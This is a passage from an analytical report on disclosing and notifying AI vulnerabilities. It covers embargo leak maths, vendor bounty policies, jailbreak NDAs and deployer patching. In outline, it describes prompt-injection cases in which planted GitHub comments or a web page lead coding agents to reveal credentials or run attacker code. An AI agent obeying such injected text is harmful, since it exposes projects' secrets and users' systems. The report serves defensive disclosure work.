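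The risk varied widely between models. McDonald and Bar Or estimated that if one conversation in 10,000 were about a sensitive topic, an eavesdropper could pick out between 5 and 20 per cent of those conversations without a false alarm for 17 of the 28 models. Google's and Amazon's models were more resistant. A coordinator in such a case manages one flaw under a single embargo, although some vendors have much stronger reasons to hurry than others.

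The flaw had no complete fix. McDonald and Bar Or tested three countermeasures, and each made the attack less effective without stopping it. They worked with providers on initial defences and published in November 2025. If they had waited for every vendor to eliminate the problem, they might never have published. Microsoft employed both researchers and hosted some of the affected models, so it was in effect both the finder and an affected vendor.

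A smaller case went more smoothly. PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* reports that malicious browser extensions could take control of AI agents in five products, including Chrome, Edge and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome. All five vendors fixed the problem and paid bounties, but vendors with bounty programmes are an especially favourable group for someone reporting a flaw.

### Why large embargoes leak

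Every vendor that joins an embargo adds another chance of a leak. Suppose each of *n* parties independently has probability *p* of leaking during the embargo. The chance that none leaks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

CERT/CC illustrates this with a probability of one in 1,000 per party, and the table also includes a less optimistic one in 100. Both figures are illustrative because nobody has measured the real rate.

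| Parties | Chance of a leak if *p* = 0.1% | Chance of a leak if *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.7% | 7% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% |
| 1,643 | 81% | Nearly 100% |

If each party has a 1 per cent chance (*p*) of breaking the embargo, an embargo among the seven vendors in CERT/CC's jailbreak note would probably hold. An embargo among 300 application vendors almost certainly would not, and one among as many vendors as CERT/CC notified about Log4j would be doubtful even at the lower rate. To keep the risk of a breach below 10 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent, a coordinator could include at most ten parties.

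CERT/CC considers shortening the embargo a more reliable way to limit leaks than notifying fewer vendors, because excluding vendors leaves their users unprotected. If the risk of a leak builds up evenly over time, cutting the embargo from 45 days to 15 lowers the chance of a leak among 100 parties from 63 to about 28 per cent. Notifying only a third of the vendors would have roughly the same effect. However, patches rushed to meet a shorter embargo may be incomplete or wrong.

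In practice, some parties are also more likely to leak than others, and one careless party can greatly raise the overall risk. If 99 vendors each have a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 9 per cent. Adding one vendor with a 10 per cent chance raises it to about 18 per cent.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Several vendors may use the same mailing list, employ the same contractor or hear the same rumour. If each party's own risk stays at 1 per cent but leaks tend to happen together, the chance of at least one leak is lower than the formula gives. At one extreme, either every party leaks or none does, and the chance is 1 per cent however many parties there are. At the other, no two parties ever leak in the same case, so the risks add up and a leak is certain with 100 parties.

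Most real dependence is probably clustering, which makes the table somewhat pessimistic. But a shared mailing list can raise each party's own risk, because a single break-in exposes the report. The calculation also leaves out cases where the flaw becomes known without a leak, for instance when another researcher, perhaps using AI, finds the same flaw.

### Publishing before every vendor is ready

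Few researchers want to publish a flaw without warning vendors first. FIRST cites a survey of about 400 researchers in which 92 per cent followed some form of coordinated disclosure and 4 per cent preferred full public disclosure. It is harder to decide whether to publish when some vendors have fixed the flaw and others have not replied.

CERT/CC considers a vendor unresponsive when it has not answered repeated messages for at least two weeks and an agreed date has passed or, if no date was agreed, six weeks have passed since its last reply. The reporter may then publish, and should send the vendor a copy a few days before. If a vendor has reviewed the report and refuses to act, the reporter no longer has to delay publication. A cooperative vendor with a good reason for needing more time may deserve an extension, but CERT/CC advises against waiting indefinitely. HiddenLayer's *Responsible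 disclosure policy* normally sets a limit of 60 days, with 30 more in special circumstances.

These rules mostly concern a reporter and one vendor. When many vendors share a flaw, publishing it because one has not responded also exposes the users of another that is working hard on a patch and needs three more weeks. The unresponsive vendor's users, who are not responsible for its silence, may suffer most because attackers will learn of the flaw while these users have no patch.

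Even so, a vendor that does not respond should not be able to delay the warning to everyone else, since secrecy does not get the flaw fixed. Publication may also be the only way to reach vendors the reporter could not identify. CERT/CC makes this point about flaws with many unknown downstream vendors and considers it a reason for shorter embargoes. This reasoning applies strongly to copied agent skills and forked example servers, whose owners are often impossible to list.

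Much then depends on whether readers can protect themselves without a patch. In 2026 CERT/CC published a note about a flaw in MS-Agent, a framework for AI agents, that let attackers run commands on the computer hosting it. According to *CERT Recently Published Vulnerability Notes*, the vendor had provided neither a patch nor a statement. Publishing was still right, because deployers could isolate the agent, reduce its permissions or restrict it to trusted input, and they had no reason to do any of this until someone told them about the flaw.

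The case for publishing the details of a jailbreak in a hosted model is weaker. CERT/CC's 2025 note named the services and described in general terms how the jailbreaks worked, but did not include the prompts. That seems defensible for low-severity problems when most of the vendors had had seven weeks' notice. It was less fair to X, and to Microsoft if nobody had told it.

Reporters can also withhold the most dangerous details for longer. CERT/CC accepts that for some vulnerabilities it may be prudent to wait until patching or obsolescence has reduced the number of vulnerable systems, as long as there is no sign that attackers know of the flaw. If a provider retires a hosted model on a known date, the reporter can publish the remaining details then. There is no such date for downloadable weights, because the provider cannot recall the copies.

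## Where can researchers report AI flaws, and on what terms?

A researcher who wants to warn many vendors about a shared flaw needs a working address for reports at each one. The large AI companies have such an address, but many smaller vendors do not. Even a vendor that welcomes reports may exclude jailbreaks or require the researcher to keep the finding secret.

### The policies of 264 AI vendors

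Piao and colleagues collected the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors as they stood in August 2025. They took the vendors from lists that Gartner, a market research firm, keeps for customers deciding what to buy. The lists covered nine kinds of product, including models, chat applications, code assistants and data science platforms. They counted each company once, under its most important product, so a company that sold both a model and a code assistant counted as a model provider.

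The researchers looked for each vendor's policy in its security.txt file (a standard file listing a website's security contact), on bug bounty platforms and through web searches. They found some kind of reporting channel at 168 vendors and none at the other 96.

| Channel for reports | Share of vendors |
|---|---|
| Bug bounty | 40% |
| Disclosure policy without payment | 16% |
| Only a contact, such as an email address | 8% |
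| None | 36% |

About a quarter of the vendors without a channel published something about their security practices, but that is little help to someone trying to report a flaw. Piao and colleagues may have overlooked a few channels, but a researcher would probably have missed them too. By comparison, 72 per cent of Fortune 100 companies run a bug bounty. Piao and colleagues think AI vendors lag because many are young companies that put growth ahead of security processes.

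Only 48 of the 264 vendors (18 per cent) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. To test the labels, two of them independently labelled the same 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Model providers were the best prepared. 48 per cent mentioned AI vulnerabilities or AI products, and only 8 per cent had no channel. Data science and machine-learning platforms were the worst, and 68 per cent had no channel. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find such platforms harder to reach than a public chatbot. That may be true of many, but attackers could reach some of the software with the ShadowMQ flaw over the internet, even though ordinary users never see it.

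The study sorts vendors into three groups by how they treat AI reports. The 46 "proactive" vendors (17 per cent) say which AI problems they want to hear about. Nine, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage reports and explain what qualifies. Another 29, such as Amazon, Apple and NVIDIA, add AI products or types of attack to their existing lists. The remaining eight, which then included OpenAI and GitHub, exclude AI issues from their main programme but accept reports without payment through a separate channel, such as a form or email address.

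The largest group, with 115 vendors (44 per cent), is "silent". These vendors take security reports without mentioning AI, though 49 of them use a bounty platform whose submission form has categories for AI vulnerabilities. A silent vendor may still fix AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, although its policy did not mention AI vulnerabilities. But a reporter cannot know in advance how such a vendor will respond.

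The other 103 vendors (39 per cent) are "restrictive". Of these, 96 have no reporting channel and seven exclude AI reports outright. One of the seven is the travel site Tripadvisor, which in December 2018 became the first vendor in the sample to mention AI in its policy.

Policies that mention AI tend to be better in other respects. About two-thirds set a time for responding to reports, compared with 31 per cent of other policies, and they offer a safe harbour far more often. Of the 33 bug bounty programmes that published rewards for AI vulnerabilities, 20 used the same scale as for other bugs, nine paid more at comparable severity and four paid less.

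### Which reports the policies accept

Piao and colleagues also counted how often the policies accepted or excluded each type of AI problem. The percentages for some types vary slightly within the paper, so the counts are more reliable.

| Type of problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to someone else's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
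| Data poisoning (tampering with what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors were most willing to accept problems described by their result, such as one customer reading another customer's data. This fits the view that a leak is a vulnerability whatever caused it. A researcher who used prompt injection to reach private files would therefore do well to start the report by saying that the files could be accessed.

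Of the 264 vendors in the sample, 14 mentioned prompt injection and ten, fewer than 4 per cent of the sample, expressly accepted reports of it. Most of the others might accept such reports but did not say whether they do.

Vendors gave various reasons for exclusions. Eight wanted evidence of a real effect on security, and seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a model. Five objected to problems that nobody could reproduce consistently, and four considered the risk low enough to accept. Two argued that they could not patch the problem; OpenAI, for instance, wrote that model security issues are not standalone vulnerabilities that it can fix directly. The reproducibility objection is the weakest, since rare failures can still do serious damage.

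Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the publicly reported incidents involving the sampled vendors, but only about 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports about such content. People who notice these problems can often report them only through a general feedback form. The 41 per cent figure may be too high, because the incidents came from a database that relies heavily on news coverage, and journalists are much more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than a stolen password.

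A more important gap for anyone disclosing a shared flaw is that Gartner's lists leave out most very small vendors, such as a two-person company selling a chatbot to dentists. Piao and colleagues also excluded deployers that only install a chatbot on their website. They warn that their results may not apply to small companies that build on ready-made AI components, and their preliminary look at such companies found no sign of policies that address AI. The true share of vendors without a reporting channel is probably well above 36 per cent.

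If 40 application vendors shared a flawed library and were typical of the sample, 36 per cent of them, or about 14, would have no channel for reports, and only about seven would have a policy that mentioned AI. The reporter could try the model provider instead, but many application vendors do not say whose model they use. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either forward relevant reports to the model provider or publish which AI services they depend on, so that reporters can contact those providers directly.

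### What the large model providers take

Several policies have changed since August 2025. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that can cause real harm but don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. It covers text from outsiders that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. It also covers agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's site at scale, leaks of proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions. OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, so a researcher who picks the wrong programme does not have to resubmit.

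OpenAI's top reward is $7,500, for severe and consistently reproducible problems reported with a clear recommendation for fixing them, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI still prefers flaws that have a discrete fix, as it did when it excluded model issues altogether.

OpenAI accepts reports of hijacked agents only if the attack works at least half the time. This saves staff from investigating chance results, but the threshold is high. A prompt injection that works one time in five would not qualify, yet an attacker who placed it in front of ten agents would have an 89 per cent chance of hijacking at least one, if the attempts were independent.

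Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI handles the most dangerous ones through temporary private campaigns, beginning with OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) in July 2025. The next, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), required a universal jailbreak, one that works across many different harmful requests. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of OpenAI's questions about biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. Researchers had three weeks to apply.

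Researchers can report flaws to Anthropic through several programmes. Its ordinary bug bounty runs on HackerOne and, according to Anthropic's page for an older unpaid programme, has absorbed that programme. Another bounty covers jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It grew out of an invitation-only programme described in HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. In July 2026 Anthropic added an unpaid programme for jailbreaks that unlock cyberattack skills in Claude Fable 5.

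In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that, among developers of leading models, only OpenAI and Anthropic have any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. They say the programmes of Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release.

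This need not contradict Piao and colleagues, who count Google and Meta among the most supportive vendors, because a company can pay well for an injection that steals a user's data and still reject a jailbreak. Meta explains what reduces a payment, such as an attacker needing internal access. Microsoft, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not list, has a separate severity table for AI vulnerabilities and had revised its AI terms more often than any other of the 264 vendors.

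Google's bounty covers attacks that affect people other than the attacker, and Google prefers to receive jailbreak reports through its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could mark a response as unsafe but had no place to describe the method behind it, and they got no acknowledgement. A legal complaint form included a question about why the content was unlawful and a notice that Google might not act on the complaint. These channels are suited to reporting one bad answer at a time, so they are not useful to a researcher reporting a technique that produces hundreds.

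SpaceXAI takes reports of model issues by email. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company about a universal jailbreak, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. One case doesn't show how the company handles reports in general, but a report this serious deserved a reply from a person.

Third parties also run bounties. The security company Protect AI relaunched huntr in 2023 as a bounty for open-source AI software, whose maintainers can rarely afford to pay for reports. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opened 0din in 2024 to pay for jailbreaks and prompt injections in other companies' models. These programmes can pay a researcher whom the vendor would turn away, but only the vendor can fix the model.

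### Who may learn of the finding

For a shared flaw, the most important term is often whether the reporter may tell anyone else. Anthropic's three routes differ considerably on this.

| Programme | Who can take part | Payment | May the researcher publish? | May the researcher tell other vendors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biological-risk campaigns | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) | Up to $25,000 in the GPT-5 campaign | Only with consent | Unclear |
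| Anthropic's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Yes | Only with consent | Unclear |
| Anthropic's ordinary bug bounty | Anyone, through an online form | Yes | After written confirmation | Free to report similar vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Anyone, without an NDA | No | Yes, once the timing is agreed | Yes |

In its ordinary bounty program, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability until it gives written permission. A separate clause leaves them free to report similar vulnerabilities. Without that clause, a researcher who found the same weakness in five vendors' products could hardly warn the other four, because they are third parties. Anthropic sets no deadline for giving permission, whereas CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days.

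The NDAs for weapons-related jailbreaks are much stricter. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them, Anthropic's terms bar participants from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without consent, and OpenAI's cover "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Unlike an embargo, which ends on an agreed date, these restrictions last until the company decides otherwise. It is also unclear whether a participant may tell a government about a jailbreak or warn another model provider that the same jailbreak works on its model.

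Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks in their article why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". When OpenAI announced a similar bounty for GPT-5.5, commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected that it would silence participants and leave those whose submissions OpenAI rejected with no recourse.

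They also complain that companies grade the reports themselves, often by rules that participants cannot see. A company that advertises how well its model withstood outside testers has a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as less severe. Gleave's organisation has good contacts at many developers but still finds that they dispute how severe flaws are and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

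A researcher who rejects these terms has few alternatives. Posting a powerful jailbreak on social media gives it to everyone. Testing a model for dangerous output can break the provider's usage rules, and the researcher may have no safe harbour. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like an independent clearinghouse to take such reports.

There is still a good case for keeping some findings confidential. A universal jailbreak for weapons questions could help someone cause mass casualties, and the researcher's evidence may include the dangerous answers. Users of a hosted model also couldn't respond to publication by installing a patch. In *AI-Cyber Workstream*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites risks of this kind as its reason for having experts review everything it publishes about AI and cyberattacks.

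Keeping a jailbreak confidential can be useful even after it is fixed. A filter that stops one wording may miss another, and a technique that no longer works on Claude may still work on a competitor's model. A ban on publishing the prompts of "resolved" jailbreaks can therefore be reasonable.

But these arguments only justify secrecy about prompts and dangerous answers, and the NDAs cover much more than that. Once a company has fixed a jailbreak, it is hard to see how anyone could do harm by knowing that it existed, how severe it was and how long the fix took. The risk that the technique works elsewhere is also a reason to let the researcher tell other providers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not object to protecting full prompts and harmful outputs, but they want researchers to be able to describe the work in general terms once there is a fix or a reasonable time has passed. That seems about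 right. They give no example of a company refusing consent when asked, so the agreements may be less restrictive in practice, but researchers have to sign before they can find out whether a company will consent.

Companies can also warn each other directly. The Frontier Model Forum has an arrangement for its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to share information about threats. A member that learns of a jailbreak could tell the others without the researcher breaking an NDA. But many affected companies are not members, including thousands of application vendors and three of the seven vendors with entries in CERT/CC's 2025 jailbreak note (DeepSeek, Mistral AI and X). Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the arrangement, because outsiders cannot tell.

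### An open programme for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme meets many of these objections. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise it but suspect that outside pressure explains its openness, because Anthropic created it after the US government's intervention over Fable 5 in June 2026. The risks from biological weapons are at least as serious, but the programme for them remains closed. The lack of payment is also odd, because Anthropic itself has warned that someone may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market if legitimate channels don't pay well.

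The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale tells researchers how Anthropic will judge what they send, which few other jailbreak programmes do. To use it, one has to know what Fable 5 is supposed to refuse. Anthropic divides cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by breaking into it | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
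| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing known malware | Allow |

Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests it considers fairly safe, so a technique that gets Fable 5 to find an easy bug may defeat a filter without being very serious. A technique that produces working ransomware, however, defeats a restriction Anthropic does not intend to relax.

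The scale also distinguishes skill at attacking from skill with language models. The capability gain score depends on whether the output would help an expert attacker or only a beginner. The ease of weaponisation score is high if someone who knows the technique can use it without much practice with language models. A jailbreak that produces expert-level attack code but requires days of careful prompting would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

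Breadth also counts, and a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth. This could understate a single exceptional result, so assessors may raise the level if, for example, a narrow technique reveals a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software. They may also raise it if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another open finding. Each level represents a risk several times greater than the one below it.

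A public scale makes it harder for a company to dismiss a serious report without explanation. A researcher can score a jailbreak and then ask where Anthropic's assessment differs. But Anthropic still makes the final decision, which depends partly on what other available models can do, and an independent researcher may not have the money or access to test those models.

### The British principles for bypass programmes

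The British government's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, give advice on running programmes for reporting AI safeguard bypasses in a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*. They distinguish bounty programmes, which pay for bypasses, from disclosure programmes, which accept them without paying. According to Professional Security, the advice draws partly on AISI's experience of judging a public contest in which people attacked AI agents.

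Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises three main principles for disclosure programmes. A programme should have a clearly defined scope, so participants know what counts as success. The developer should review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing the conversation.

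OpenAI's GPT-5 campaign had a clear criterion for success, since a participant had to get answers to all ten questions. Google's feedback button works poorly for tracking and explaining a report, because users receive no reference number and cannot describe a method. Easy reproduction also matters when a jailbreak works on several models, because each provider has to repeat the test separately.

The NCSC and AISI warn that sorting and managing reports can be a lot of work, and that a programme does not by itself make a model safer. A small application vendor would probably do better to publish a monitored email address than to launch a jailbreak bounty it cannot staff. On shared flaws, the two bodies mostly list open problems: how companies should work together on attacks that transfer between models, how public programmes should be, and how to judge severity without knowing where people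 have deployed the model. Anthropic's scale only partly solves the last problem, because it does not take deployment into account.

### Three bounties and no advisory

These arrangements can work badly even when every vendor has a bounty and accepts the report, as a case made public in April 2026 shows. Security engineer Aonan Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University found the same prompt-injection weakness in AI agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft-owned GitHub. The agents operate within GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on software projects. In the attack, which Guan called "Comment and Control", an outsider could plant text on GitHub that made the agent reveal the project's passwords and access keys.

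BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat* gives the dates below, and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes the later changes to Anthropic's and Google's products.

| Product | Reported | Paid | Bounty | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | 17 October 2025 | 25 November 2025 | $100 | Disabled one tool and added a warning to the documentation |
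| Google's Gemini CLI Action | 29 October 2025 | 20 January 2026 | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the system prompt |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | 8 February 2026 | 4 March 2026 | $500 | Deployed a fix, but called the problem a known architectural limitation |

The payments bear little relation to the severity. Anthropic rated the flaw critical and raised its score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 after Guan showed that it could expose more sensitive credentials, but paid the smallest bounty. The three bounties totaled $1,937. GitHub first replied that the flaw was a known issue it could not reproduce. It later reopened the report and told the researchers that their work had "sparked some great internal discussions".

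*Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that none of the three companies issued a CVE ID or an advisory. The companies did not answer Lyons's questions, so their reasons must be inferred from what they told the researchers and wrote in their documentation. GitHub called the problem architectural, which suggests that it did not see a discrete bug to announce. Anthropic's documentation now warns that its tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and that people should use it only on contributions they trust. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* attributes the silence to the lack of an established way to disclose flaws in AI agents, which current fixes only partly address.

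For part of this period, there was a good reason not to disclose the flaw publicly. Anthropic released its fix in November 2025, but GitHub did not receive a report until February. An advisory from Anthropic in November could have led attackers to try the same approach on Google's and GitHub's agents while both were still vulnerable. The researchers reported each product separately, over nearly four months. A coordinator would probably have told all three vendors at once and set a common disclosure date.

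That reason no longer applied once GitHub had deployed its fix in March, and certainly not after Guan published the research in April. Guan told Lyons that some users were still on a vulnerable version and might never find out. Their security scanners had no CVE ID to match, and a warning in the documentation reaches only those who go back and read it. The flaw could expose credentials, so it is a vulnerability by the outcome test, whether or not the underlying weakness in language models can be fixed. The companies could have published an advisory that included the partial fix and recommended limiting what the agent can access.

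The fixes were partial. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's agent still had the same tools as before, and that the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle if someone adapted it, though the team had not attempted a full bypass. Guan recommended giving each agent only the tools and credentials its task requires. Deployers can often do this without waiting for the vendor if someone explains to them why it is necessary.

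Microsoft soon disclosed a related problem in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which could expose a project's secrets when it processed untrusted text. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) describes further research, presented at the Black Hat security conference in August, showing that a single malicious GitHub issue could compromise coding agents. All three vendors released mitigations. Anthropic had become a CNA a few days earlier, and this time its part had a CVE ID, CVE-2026-54316.

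Despite apparent progress, the terms for reporting AI flaws are not settled. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 1 September that a researcher had used a web page to make Claude Code run an attacker's code in up to 80 per cent of attempts. Anthropic replied that the product was working as designed. An attack on one of OpenAI's agents with that success rate would have passed the 50 per cent threshold for the company's safety bounty.

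## How do warnings and fixes reach the companies that deploy AI?

After a vendor has written a fix, the organisations that run its product may stay vulnerable for months. In *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification*, Chen and van der Ham-de Vos (2025) call warning those organisations "notification" and treat it as separate from disclosure. Unlike disclosure, notification concerns a flaw that is already known, possibly to attackers too. A disclosure counts as large once it involves five vendors, but a notification campaign can involve thousands of organisations. They found that agreed practices for notification at that scale were still lacking.

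### Three routes from the maintainer to the deployer

Suppose a shop's support chatbot uses a library with a bug that lets one customer read another's orders, and the library's maintainers release a fix. How soon the shop's customers are safe depends on how the shop runs the chatbot.

If the application vendor hosts the chatbot, it installs the repaired library once and every shop has the fix the same day. A model provider can change a hosted model in the same way. The shop has nothing to install, but it may not be told about the flaw, as happened when three vendors paid bounties for one flaw and published no advisory. Model providers also often let application vendors stay on a specific dated version of a model so that its behaviour doesn't shift, and a fix in the newest version doesn't protect a chatbot that still calls an older one.

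If the shop installed the chatbot as a package, the fix has to pass through the application vendor first. The vendor must notice the library's new release, check that it doesn't break anything and publish its own release, which each shop then installs. If the vendor takes 20 days and the shop another 30, the shop is exposed for 50 days after the maintainers publish their patch.

Warnings and fixes are slowest to reach self-hosted copies that nobody tracks. Perhaps a developer at the shop forked an open-source chatbot two years ago, changed it and then left the company. No vendor lists the shop as a customer, and the copy doesn't update automatically. Someone at the shop has to hear about the flaw, remember that the copy exists and rewrite the fix for the changed code. Most owners of forked example servers and copied agent skills are in this position.

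### Advisories, bills of materials and VEX

A deployer can check an advisory against a list of what it runs. This works well for products it bought by name, but an advisory for a faulty library names only the library. A shop that knows only that it has a chatbot can't tell whether the chatbot uses that library.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is meant to close that gap. It is a machine-readable list of the components in a product and their versions, usually in the standard SPDX or CycloneDX format. The application vendor supplies it with the product, and the shop searches it when an advisory appears. A match does not prove that the chatbot uses the faulty part. The vendor can clarify this with a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which lists the product's status for a particular vulnerability as not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. A "not affected"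 status should come with a reason, such as that the faulty code never runs.

With all three documents, the shop could learn within minutes that its chatbot contains the library, that the bug affects it and which release has the fix. In practice, matching flaws to products often fails. At a CVE Program (2026) forum on 30 July, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in a component to the products that contain it. Bad matches also produce false alarms, which people have to sort by hand. Olandt recommended putting package URLs in SBOMs. These are standard strings that identify a package and its source, so two companies can be sure they mean the same one.

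That helps with published libraries, but AI products contain much else. An SBOM made by scanning a product's files will usually miss a model that the product rents over the internet, because the model isn't in those files. It will also miss copied code. An SBOM for a product built on SGLang would list SGLang but wouldn't show that one file came from vLLM. Some vendors produce an AI bill of materials, which also lists models and training data. An entry that gives only a model's name is of limited use, since the provider may replace the model while the list stays the same.

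VEX was designed for bugs that are either present or absent, so it does not suit prompt injection well. A vendor whose filter stops most hostile instructions could label its chatbot "affected" indefinitely, or "not affected" even though the filter sometimes fails. A product with no VEX statement or CVE ID is not necessarily safe, and a small vendor with no address for vulnerability reports is unlikely to publish VEX statements. Deployers can get some of the same information by asking, before they buy, which models and libraries a product uses and how the vendor will announce changes.

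### One chatbot, two severity ratings

Even with a perfect match, the deployer still has to decide how urgent the problem is. Ray Carney of the security company Tenable told the CVE forum that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether a given organisation should deal with it first.

Suppose a garden centre and an online pharmacy use the same chatbot, and a prompt injection lets outsiders control what it looks up and, to some extent, what it tells customers. The garden centre's chatbot can read only pages that are already public. The pharmacy has connected its chatbot to customer records, including prescriptions. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, and lets deployers adjust the vendor's score for their own circumstances. Under version 3.1, the scores could come out like this:

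| Who is scoring | Possible loss of confidentiality | Possible loss of integrity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor, assuming a typical bad case | High | Low | 8.2 (high) |
| The garden centre | None | Low | 5.3 (medium) |
| The pharmacy, whose records are unusually sensitive | High | Low | 9.6 (critical) |

The garden centre can reasonably wait for its next scheduled update, while the pharmacy should probably disconnect the records the same day. If the garden centre later adds an order lookup, its old rating will be wrong, and nobody will send it a new advisory.

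When a patch exists and is easy to install, it makes sense to install it without first debating whether the vulnerability is exploitable. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the forum that engineers can take longer to have that debate than they would to fix the vulnerability. But when the only remedy is to take away the chatbot's access to records, the pharmacy's customers lose something they use, so the pharmacy has to weigh the risk.

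### Lovable and its customers

In the case of Lovable, a Swedish app-building service, the main difficulty was deciding who had to act. Lovable helps customers connect their apps to databases run by another company, Supabase. The apps communicate with the database directly from the visitor's browser, so protection depends largely on row-level security, database rules that set who may read or change each record. In many apps these rules were missing or wrong.

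Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, noticed the problem in one app on 20 March 2025. He and a colleague then checked 1,645 apps from Lovable's showcase. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) reports that 170 of them (10.3 per cent) exposed data such as names, payment details and secret keys for other services. The scan covered only home pages, so it may have missed some exposed apps, and the showcased apps were not a random sample.

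Palmer had first posted about the original app on X, where Lovable told him there was no issue. He emailed the company about the wider problem on 21 March. By his account, it confirmed receipt three days later and did not reply again. On 14 April another engineer posted on X about extracting home addresses and personal debts from Lovable apps, and Palmer sent Lovable a formal notice with a 45-day deadline. Lovable released a security scan on 24 April, but Palmer found that it checked only whether an app had access rules, not whether they worked. He published on 29 May, 69 days after his first email.

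*The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in April Lovable told users their sites were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", while advising a human security review for sensitive data. When the report came out, the company conceded that "we're not yet where we want to be in terms of security". It still disputed the CVE record. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025) is tagged "Disputed" and includes Lovable's argument that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own app.

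This argument has some merit, since only the customer knows which data should be public, and Albergotti points out that online services, rather than the tools used to build them, have traditionally been liable for security. But Lovable sold its product to people with no technical training. Alex Stamos, SentinelOne's security chief, told Albergotti that a developer can safely let users connect directly to a database, but that the odds of doing it correctly are "extremely low". Replit's chief executive, though a competitor, made the fair point that novices cannot be expected to audit such settings.

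The CVE rules count insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, so the record is justified if Palmer is right about what Lovable generated, even though customers also had to correct their own databases. The record's other tag, "Exclusively Hosted Service", is misleading because it suggests that customers can leave the repair to Lovable. According to Palmer, Lovable had still not notified its users when he published.

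Reports about individual apps have also gone unanswered. In 2026, The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* described an education app built with Lovable that exposed 18,697 user records, including thousands of student accounts. The researcher who found the exposure reported it to Lovable's support team, which closed the ticket without responding.

### Many small apps with the same mistake

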